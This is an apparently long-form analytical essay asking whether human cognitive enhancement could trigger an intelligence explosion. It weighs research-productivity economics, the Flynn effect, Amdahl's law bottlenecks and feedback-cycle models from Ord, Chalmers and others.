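The 25 percent figure is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, partly because it assumes that λ is 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which implies a λ well below 1. If λ were 0.5, the same history would give a β of about 1.55, because headcount growth would have contributed less and a smaller increase in difficulty would explain the record.

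The effect of enhancement would then depend on whether an enhanced researcher is as likely to duplicate someone else's work as two ordinary ones are. If she is, technology still ends up 25 percent higher. If she avoids the duplication, perhaps because she doesn't repeat what she has already tried, it ends up 56 percent higher. So a better researcher may contribute more than the headcount evidence suggests.

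β might also be lower than 3.1 for other reasons. A second meta-analysis in the same survey found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of ideas. With a β of 0.5 and λ back at 1, growth would still be 2.9 percent fifty years after the treatment, and technology would be nearly twice as advanced as on its old path. Anyone living through those decades would find it hard to tell this from a lasting rise. However, studies of this kind measure ideas in different ways, including patents and TFP, so their values of β may not be comparable with 3.1.

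### Problems with the measurements

Guzey and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues never measured ideas. Nobody knows what the natural unit of an idea is, and the choice of unit changes the result. If each idea in chip research adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data imply that productivity rose more than 64,000-fold.

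In their reply, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit but say that their subject is exponential growth, which has become harder to sustain however one defines an idea. I. J. Good's argument and its later versions also concern the speed of technological progress, so this reply is sufficient here. The paper's title may be misleading, but a proponent of an intelligence explosion still has to explain why 18 times the research effort did not make chips improve faster.

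The criticism of TFP, on which the figure of 3.1 for β depends, is more damaging. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although Italians had not lost the know-how they had in 1970. TFP also reflects recessions, bad management and capital stuck in the wrong firms, and it largely misses free services such as Wikipedia.

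A related objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of finding ideas rather than observe it. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares the economy to a vehicle that burns more and more fuel while its speed rises at a constant rate. A leak in the fuel line could explain this, but an observer might instead conclude that acceleration gets harder at higher speeds, and even calculate a β of around 3.

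When a field grows 18-fold, it may have to hire less able people, in which case the number of researchers overstates the increase in effort. Bloom and colleagues say they already correct for this by using wages, because less talented researchers earn less. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows ability closely enough for this to work. They cite the engineer Steve Wozniak, who earned 25,000 dollars at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 percent more than the average man with a four-year degree, shortly before he and Steve Jobs started selling Apple computers.

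This objection matters especially for enhancement, which would raise talent directly. If effective effort in chips rose only about fourfold, and the rest of the 18-fold increase was dilution, then effective effort doubled about every twenty years instead of every ten. Doubling every researcher's output would then put the field twenty years ahead, though only as a one-off gain. Guzey and colleagues need several generous assumptions at once to eliminate the decline completely, and they themselves consider it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for Moore's law stayed constant.

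Research may also lose some of its effect on growth between the laboratory and the market. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, compared American firms' research spending with their patents and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not account for had declined.

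Asterisk gives figures from an earlier version of the paper. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the ratio might not have risen at all. Breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. The essay's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding good inventions, so less productive firms keep their customers.

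Patents are an imperfect measure too, because a company may file more of them to defend itself in lawsuits without inventing anything more. But if Fort and colleagues are right, part of the apparent rise in difficulty in the TFP figures is a failure to use inventions. Smarter researchers would then keep producing more inventions year after year, and β would be lower for discovery itself than for the economy. This would help the cycle of enhancement only if the inventions reached people, which for a better brain implant would require hospitals to buy it.

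### The Flynn effect

Scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, which provides a rough test of what happens when researchers become more intelligent rather than more numerous. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Pietschnig and Voracek, in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), combined results from 31 countries and nearly four million people and found an average rise of about 2.8 IQ points a decade between 1909 and 2013.

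A gain of three IQ points a decade is large, especially at the top of the range. On a normal curve, it would make people above the old cutoff for the top 1 percent about two thirds more common after ten years. Yet American productivity growth did not accelerate. The TFP data that Bloom and colleagues used rose in roughly a straight line from 1950 to 2014, which means the percentage growth rate was falling.

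Flynn thought this was a reason to distrust the scores. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he reported that Dutch conscripts had gained about 20 points in thirty years. He argued that if the gain were real, the Netherlands should have been going through an obvious cultural renaissance, but he found no sign that anyone had noticed one. Extending the trend backwards also gives absurd results. The average person of 1900 would score around 65 or 70 on recent norms, close to the usual cutoff for intellectual disability, but people in 1900 ran railways and understood the rules of their favourite sports.

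The gains are largest on abstract puzzles, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. Flynn came to think that schooling and modern work had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases. That skill is useful but narrower than intelligence. Wicherts and colleagues, in *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (2004), examined several sets of scores and found that a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully account for the gains. Some of the rise must come from changes in how people deal with the tests.

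But better nutrition and less childhood disease could well have improved brains, as they increased height, so some of the rise may reflect real gains in ability. The gains also don't seem to be confined to low scorers. In *The Flynn Effect Puzzle* (2011), Wai and Putallaz studied thirty years of American talent-search scores and found gains among the top 5 percent of students, mainly in mathematics.

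A defender of the progress premise can also reply that progress would have been slower without the gains in ability. If ideas do get harder to find, something must offset this to keep growth constant, and rising ability may be part of it. The effect could easily be too small to see. In Agarwal and Gaule's data on the Mathematical Olympiad, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 30 percent more publications. If IQ worked the same way, which is a crude assumption, three points a decade would raise research output by about half a percent a year. With a β of 3.1, this would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, too little to distinguish from the other causes of change in TFP.

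So the Flynn effect can't rule out a modest benefit from higher intelligence. It is better evidence against the claim that any general rise in ability will set off a runaway. Richer societies fed and taught their children better, the children scored higher, and some of them became researchers, so most of the cycle was already in place without setting off a runaway. In some countries the gains have since reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that scores in Norway fell among men born after the mid-1970s, and that the same decline appeared between brothers, which points to an environmental cause.

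### Population and the long run

The best historical case for the progress premise is the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which covers a much longer period. Kremer argued that for most of history, larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn allowed populations to grow.

His simplest model assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone can use the invention, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the size of the population. It also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that when people are close to subsistence, a better plough doesn't make them richer for long, because more of their children survive and the population grows until there is just enough food to go round again. Population therefore rises along with technology, and its growth rate should be proportional to its size.

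Suppose a population of one billion grows by 0.5 percent a year, and its growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles. It grows by 1 percent a year at two billion and 2 percent at four billion. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50 and the third 25. All the remaining doublings together take another 25 years, so the population in the equation becomes infinite after 200 years. This is an explosion in the strict sense, and it doesn't require enhancing anyone's brain.

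Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population going back to one million BC and found that it fitted fairly well until about 1960. He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several populations from one another, and the model predicts that the regions with more people would have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, followed by Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering, and then Tasmania, whose inhabitants had simpler tools than the mainland Australians. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out.

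The fit has weaknesses. Figures for prehistoric populations are mostly guesses. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data could equally reflect long periods of slow growth followed by one exceptional change, the Industrial Revolution. Population size also does not explain why that revolution began in Britain rather than China, which had many times more people. The comparison of isolated regions covers only five cases, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

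Even so, Kremer's evidence makes it hard to claim that more minds never speed up progress. It is also compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) notes that progress can accelerate even while each comparable improvement takes more work, as long as the resources for making improvements grow fast enough. Besides the number of contributors, he mentions writing, printing and digital networks, which let people build on earlier results without repeating the work.

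The acceleration depended on a link between technology and the number of people, and that link has broken. From the 1960s onwards, population growth slowed as people in richer countries had fewer children. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion and is growing by less than 1 percent a year. Research effort has kept rising because countries have employed a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Enhancement would have to replace the link by repeatedly making each researcher more productive.

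## What besides intelligence limits discovery

When a country hires more researchers, it usually pays for more laboratories too. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, so the increase they found includes microscopes, technicians and test animals as well as researchers. A pill that made every biologist think twice as fast would not add microscopes or make cell cultures grow faster. Doubling how fast researchers think may therefore fall far short of doubling their output.

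Economists call two inputs complementary when adding more of one helps little without more of the other. A shoemaker who makes twice as many left shoes but no more right shoes has no more pairs to sell. If thinking and experiments are complementary in this way, smarter researchers will have better ideas but spend most of their time waiting for experimental results.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits, because some steps in a program have to run one after another. The rule that now carries his name works for any job in which only one part gets faster:

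speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original total time spent on the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, and researchers spend five of them thinking and five waiting for experiments and patients. If they think 100 times faster, the thinking takes about 18 days, but the project still takes a little over five years. That makes the project 1.98 times as fast, and even instant thought would only double its speed.

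| Share of time spent thinking | Speedup if thinking is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The same formula is a useful check on dramatic forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. To fit a century into five years, progress has to be 20 times faster, so the parts of research that can't speed up must take no more than 5 percent of the time today. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), an essay by Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI might deliver a thousand years of science in one. That leaves at most 0.1 percent for everything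 that can't speed up, or about two hours in a working year. The essay adds the condition that the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor, but sceptics mainly dispute that this condition would hold.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers tackle bigger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. Researchers who could think faster might likewise switch to projects that need more thought and fewer experiments. They could also run many drug projects side by side, if they could find the money and the patients. This would produce more drugs, but each one would still take five years, so it would not speed up a cycle in which every round has to wait for the results of the last.

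### Trials, machines, training and permission

Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing and trials took most of the eleven months in between, and designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only about two days. In the last trial, some 30,000 volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease.

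The two days it took to design the coronavirus vaccine leave out more than a decade of earlier research on messenger RNA and coronavirus proteins, much of which was thinking. But the vaccine's trial was also unusually fast. Heart disease kills slowly, so the study that established in 1994 that a statin saves the lives of heart patients followed 4,444 people for more than five years.

A lack of equipment can delay a discovery for decades. Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964. Physicists at CERN found the particle in 2012, using a 27-kilometre ring of magnets that cost several billion dollars. Smarter physicists might have designed a cheaper machine, or worked out the particle's mass in advance and known where to look, but they would still have needed to build something very large.

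Training takes time too. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that because nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, each new generation has to study for longer or learn a narrower field as the frontier moves outwards. He tested this with American patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of more than 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. People who invented alone became about 6 percent more specialized each decade, judging by how rarely they switched fields.

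The microprocessor is his example of what specialization does. Ted Hoff had the original idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

Inventors start at nearly the same age in every field, about 29, whether they work on furniture or nuclear technology. To explain this, Benjamin Jones argues that people would avoid a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income, so those who enter a difficult field learn a smaller part of it and work in teams. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

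The extra years of study alone reduce research time only slightly. A delay of 0.66 years is less than 2 percent of a career that runs from age 29 to 65. Specialization may slow discovery more, because an idea that combines two fields now often requires two people to meet and understand each other. *Against the burden of knowledge*, a sequel to the essay that compared the economy to a vehicle, disputes the claim that having to learn more makes ideas harder to find. It suggests other reasons for slow progress, such as growing barriers between ideas and products, or scientific institutions that waste the extra money they get.

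Of the limits on discovery, enhancement would most directly ease the burden of knowledge. Someone who learned twice as fast and remembered more might have mastered both Hoff's field and Faggin's. But no amount of intelligence would shorten the wait for volunteers in a vaccine trial to catch Covid-19.

Even a finished invention may need approval before people can use it. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues published a way to make rice that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve this "golden rice" for commercial growing, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024. Some of the delay was scientific, since the first version contained too little beta-carotene, but much of it came from regulation and public opposition.

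Adoption can be just as slow when nobody objects. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. To get the full benefit, owners had to rebuild factories laid out around a steam engine, and most waited until the old buildings wore out.

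### Whether the capacity to invent lies in brains at all

Some critics think that a list of bottlenecks concedes too much, because it still treats the brain as central and everything else as an obstacle. François Chollet, the engineer who created the AI programming tool Keras, made this criticism in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes much of it. Chollet argues that problem-solving ability belongs mainly to civilization, with its books, computers and institutions. He says a smart person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that in the modern world "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". He also argues that if brainpower were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would already be solving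 the great outstanding problems and taking over the world.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar argument with chimpanzees. In a passage quoted in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (Sotala, 2017), he writes that a tribe of thirty humans and a tribe of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little". Humans gain more power because language lets millions of them accumulate knowledge. Much of that knowledge is tacit, such as how to work the controls on an oil rig, and people learn it only by practice.

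Much historical evidence supports this view. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of tools, and notes that human intelligence has changed little over historical time. Techne, however, has changed enormously. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that every earlier leap came from a new form of social organization rather than better individual brains. Its example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. The Tasmanians in Kremer's comparison fit the same pattern, since they differed from the mainland Australians in population size rather than in brains.

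But all this evidence comes from cases in which tools and numbers changed while brains stayed much the same. It proves that invention can speed up without better brains, but we can't use it to measure the effect of better brains. The one case in which brains did change is the split between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky uses as a test in MIRI's reply: anyone who argues that greater intelligence would achieve little should also explain why humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees.

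Studies of precocious children and young mathematicians found that people with very high IQs produce considerably more than other people in similar surroundings, so Chollet's point that they don't take over the world is also weaker than it sounds. But among equally high scorers in the Olympiad, those from poor countries went on to publish less. Intelligence and surroundings therefore both matter, as one would expect if they are complementary.

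Vinding doesn't go as far as Chollet. He calls differences in IQ "clearly consequential in many contexts" and objects mainly to the idea that intelligence is one thing that could take off on its own. If a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, he argues, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding (2020) therefore treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as basically the question of whether the economy can grow explosively.

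He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. For decades, Intel has used its own chips in the computers that design its next chips. This feedback cycle produced steady progress, and Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares belief in a sudden explosion to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Told that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, this person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson expects the same of intelligence, and adds that good software ideas mostly have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to run them. In a passage reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), he also claims that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses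 and that most economic progress does not come from basic research. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the studies Hanson cites are less conclusive than he implies.

Hanson argues against the idea that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. He accepts that smarter machines may greatly increase growth across the economy. His argument works well against the idea that one enhanced genius would transform science, but it hardly applies to a treatment that millions of people take. If invention depends on the whole society, making engineers, nurses, factory managers and regulators smarter should help too.

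### Replies to the bottlenecks

Loosemore and Goertzel respond to a list of possible limits drawn up by the futurist Anders Sandberg. Their answers are about AI, and several don't apply to people.

| Proposed limit | Answer for AI | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI | Probably similar, once a treatment had proved itself |
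| Slow experiments | More intelligence would find faster methods | The same answer applies |
| Complex software | The AI can leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | A living brain can't move |
| Scarce hardware | Hardware gets cheaper, and owners can copy a trained AI | Nobody can copy a trained scientist |
| Communication between minds | Research divides into parts that need little contact | Applies in part, but people communicate slowly |
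| Signal speed | Electronics could be at least a thousand times faster than neurons | Doesn't apply to neurons |

Loosemore and Goertzel concede that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but they think we can't tell in advance which ones. A researcher who seems to need a slowly growing silicon crystal might, if she were clever enough, get the same information from a tiny experiment that takes minutes. They also point out that companies complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not about how long natural processes take. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time.

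A sensible laboratory divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on scientists buys about as much progress as the last dollar spent on equipment and faster testing, so it should be no surprise when both seem scarce at once. Experiments could probably go somewhat faster, but that is no reason to expect them to go a thousand times faster.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is more cautious. He guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50-fold, and that processors 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most fivefold. Under Amdahl's law, the first guess means that thinking takes up about 98 percent of the time, so faster processors could speed up progress by only about 2 percent. If they sped it up more than that, researchers must be able to substitute thinking and computing for each other. Yudkowsky does say that the faster thinkers would choose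 smaller experiments that need less computing power. These are guesses, but this substitution is the main reason to think that Amdahl's law understates what intelligence can do.

Yudkowsky also cites the chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, advised by four strong players. This is decent evidence that one excellent mind can outdo a large, badly connected group. But discovery can also be limited by physical delays that chess doesn't have, such as waiting for cells to grow in an experiment.

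### Mathematics and medicine

Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone in his study. He announced a proof in 1993, but a referee found a gap, and he needed another year to repair it with Richard Taylor's help. Nearly all of that time was thinking, so a Wiles who thought ten times faster might have finished in under a year. Checking a proof is mostly thinking too. Referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the densest way to stack spheres and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was right. Smarter referees would have finished sooner, and computer programs can now check proofs written in a suitable formal language.

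In medicine, smarter researchers have three main ways round the wait, and each works only up to a point.

Researchers can replace some experiments with simulation. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins within hours or less, while laboratory work on a single protein could take months or years. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. Researchers who know a protein's shape also still have to test how a drug affects patients.

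Researchers can shorten some experiments by measuring an early sign of recovery instead of waiting to see who dies. This worked for HIV, where they measured the amount of virus in the blood, but it failed for heart disease. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often come before sudden death. In 1989, a trial that counted deaths showed that patients on two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on a placebo. With a better theory of the heart, doctors might have foreseen this, but they needed the slow trial to find out that their theory was wrong.

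Better institutions probably offer the quickest gains. The British RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and by June had found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Its organisers kept the paperwork short and recruited through ordinary hospitals across the country. Devising these methods didn't take superhuman intelligence, though smarter officials might use them more often. The trial was also quick because Covid-19 patients usually recover or die within weeks. The same methods would cut the delays before and after a trial of a dementia drug, but not the years it takes for dementia to develop.

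If thinking takes up 90 percent of the time in mathematics and 30 percent in medicine, researchers who thought twice as fast would make progress about 1.8 times as fast in mathematics and 1.2 times as fast in medicine. Those percentages are plausible, but they are only guesses. Most other fields probably fall in between. Software is closer to mathematics, while farming research, which has to wait for yearly harvests, is closer to medicine.

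This order is a problem for an intelligence explosion that depends on enhancing human brains. Developers of a new drug, gene edit or implant that raises intelligence have to test it on living people, and it takes years to learn whether it is safe and whether it improves a person's research. Enhanced researchers would therefore greatly speed up mathematics but only slightly speed up the development of the next enhancement.

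## When a feedback cycle becomes an explosion

Feedback between technology and intelligence already exists, but it has not become an explosion. Intel uses its own chips to design the next ones. In rich societies, better food and schooling raise children's scores on intelligence tests, and some of those children become researchers.

The feedback premise requires only that some technological progress make people better at research, and a slightly better textbook would be enough. The compounding premise is much harder to satisfy, because the gains have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each round of improvement has to finish soon enough to matter.

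### Growth below and above the threshold

The simplest model of a feedback cycle makes the speed of progress depend on the level already reached:

dA/dt = k · A^r

A is the level of technology, k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly the present level feeds back into further progress. Suppose an index of technology starts at 100 and initially grows by 2 percent a year.

| r | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 99 years |
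|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 298 |
| 0.5 | 156 | 225 | 306 | 396 |
| 1 | 165 | 272 | 448 | 724 |
| 1.5 | 178 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,000,000 |

With an r of 0 there is no feedback, and the index gains two points every year. With an r of 0.5 the yearly gains get larger but shrink as a percentage of the index. An r of 1 gives exponential growth at a constant 2 percent a year. With an r above 1, the growth rate rises as the index does. In the bottom row it reaches 4 percent when the index is at 400 and 8 percent at 1,600, and the index becomes infinite in year 100.

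Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A singularity is a sign that some factor the model leaves out must take over before that date.

Even with an r above 1, dramatic change may be a long way off. If g is the initial growth rate, the time until the singularity is 1/(g(r − 1)). If growth starts at 2 percent a year, that is 50 years for an r of 2 and 500 years for an r of 1.1.

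### How much enhancement has to give back

The research production function shows what r would be for enhanced people. It makes the speed of progress equal to δ · L^λ · A^(1−β), where λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose the number of researchers stays fixed at N, and each 1 percent advance in technology raises every researcher's output by θ percent. Effective research effort L is then N · A^θ, and substituting this gives

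dA/dt = δ · N^λ · A^(1 + λθ − β)

So r = 1 + λθ − β, and growth accelerates only if λθ is greater than β.

If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the value that fits American productivity since the 1930s, an explosion requires θ to exceed 3.1. Each doubling of technology would then have to multiply each researcher's output by more than 8.6. At the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, technology doubles about every 41 years.

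By the crude conversion from Olympiad scores, one standard deviation of IQ adds about 30 percent to research output. At that rate, an 8.6-fold increase would take about eight standard deviations, or more than 120 IQ points. The Flynn effect added about a tenth of that in the same time. Researchers would need another 120 points during the next doubling, and these gains would only keep growth constant.

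Changing λ does little to lower the threshold, because the historical record determines only the ratio of β to λ. If λ is 0.5, β is about 1.55, and θ still has to exceed 3.1. The threshold falls to 1.55 only if enhanced researchers avoid the duplication that extra researchers cause. The 3.1 already largely accounts for the help researchers got from computers and better instruments over the period, so enhancement would have to supply its θ on top of that help.

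A θ below the threshold could still be very valuable if the number of researchers kept growing. The table below again uses λ = 1 and β = 3.1.

| θ | Fixed number of researchers | Workforce growing fast enough to sustain 2% without enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Growth fades towards zero | Growth stays at 2% |
| 1 | Fades more slowly | Rises to about 3% and stays there |
| 2 | Fades more slowly still | Rises to about 5.6% and stays there |
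| 3.1 | Stays constant | Keeps rising |
| 4 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising, faster |

A θ of 1 would therefore produce a lasting rise in growth but no explosion. Even that rise depends on a research workforce that grows by about 6 percent a year, which no country can keep up forever.

Most technology, such as a better jet engine, raises A without making anyone a better scientist, so θ for technology as a whole could easily be well below 1. But Ord describes models in which AI software can already do research as well as people, and A measures how efficiently that software uses its computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, so θ is exactly 1. Growth then accelerates if λ exceeds the β for software, which need not be close to 3.1. Ord adds that these models describe an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence.

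Sunehag reaches a similar condition from computer science. His criterion for recursive self-improvement is that each system helps build a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. A country that sustains its growth by doubling its number of scientists every 13 years does not meet that criterion.

### Proportionality and extendible methods

Chalmers states the compounding premise in generations instead of years. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, ability reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. For an explosion, the thesis only has to hold for one kind of mind, over enough generations to get far beyond human ability.

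The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each gain is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, the total converges on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every gain to be at least a certain size. This requirement makes the argument valid, but it doesn't show that real gains would stay that large. Chalmers accepted that this is the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper focused on it.

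He also distinguishes methods of producing intelligence that people can easily improve, which he calls extendible, from those they can't. Almost any program can be improved, so a programmer who wrote one with human-level intelligence could probably soon write a better one. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Chalmers allows that genetic engineering might change this. In his argument, an extendible method only has to get past the human level, because smarter minds would then come up with new methods.

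A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel that fits human enhancement better than it fits AI. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Yet teachers have trained teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers points out that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may make the gains shrink. He thinks a defender of the AI argument can reply that designing machines is different. That reply is weaker for an explosion from enhanced people, because every round of enhancement also has to work on a human brain.

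In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) says the central question is the rate of return on cognitive reinvestment. An investor who reinvests her interest earns interest on it. Similarly, a mind that puts its thinking into improving minds may get more thinking out, and how much more depends on the rate of return. Yudkowsky proposed that everyone in the debate write down a curve for these returns and say which rival curves are ruled out by the historical record, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs.

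Someone who expects enhanced people to set off an explosion has to argue either that θ would be above 3 or that the usual measurements of β are much too high. The criticisms of productivity statistics make the second argument reasonable, but the true β would have to be far below the measured value, since even a θ of 1 would be impressive.

### Generation time

The equations above assume that every improvement feeds back at once, but real cycles work in rounds. Ord gives the example of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. The sound must travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone before the amplifier can make it louder again, so at a distance of 30 metres the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. Steps that short make little difference, but a round of enhancement could take years or decades.

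Ord shows that a cycle with a fixed generation time can never reach a singularity. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

Growth can still be much faster than exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at 2 and each round adds the square of its current level. It grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four rounds. If the feedback were continuous, the same rule would give an r of 2 and a singularity. In fixed rounds, the quantity grows faster than any exponential curve but never becomes infinite.

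A singularity requires the rounds to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. He imagined that AI systems took over the research that keeps computers getting faster. Whenever computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also think twice as fast, so they need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, a quarter and so on:

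2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff also assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of research, but chip research has needed more and more people.

Shorter and shorter rounds don't always lead to a singularity. Suppose the first round takes a year, and the next ones take half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. A million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total time keeps growing without limit, so there is no singularity. If the rounds instead take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, all of them together take less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this difference, and Ord turns it into a general theorem that a singularity occurs if and only if all the rounds together take a finite time and all the gains together add up to infinity.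 The gains can therefore stay the same size from round to round, as long as the rounds shrink fast enough.

Human enhancement could not follow Solomonoff's series for long. Suppose the first round takes 20 years because an enhanced child has to grow up and become a scientist, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. In the sixth round, the child would have to go from birth to a discovery in seven and a half months. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for childhood, but researchers would still have to wait for trial results, and patients would still have to learn more before they could make discoveries with their improved brains.

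Ord thinks AI would also reach a minimum generation time, though a much shorter one. If each round still multiplied ability by a fixed factor, growth would then be exponential at a constant, faster rate than before, until it approached some ceiling and flattened out. The growth rate would rise only while the rounds were getting shorter. That period could still change the world enormously. Ord notes that if AI made its own development ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

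### Two cycles over fifty years

Each round of one feedback cycle might take 25 years, about a human generation, and multiply ability by 1.5. Each round of another might take half a year and multiply ability by only 1.1.

| | 25-year rounds | Half-year rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per round | 50% | 10% |
| Rounds in 50 years | 2 | 100 |
| Growth per year | 1.6% | 21% |
| Ability after 50 years | 2.25 times | about 13,800 times |

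To keep up with the half-year cycle, the 25-year cycle would have to multiply ability by about 117 in every round.

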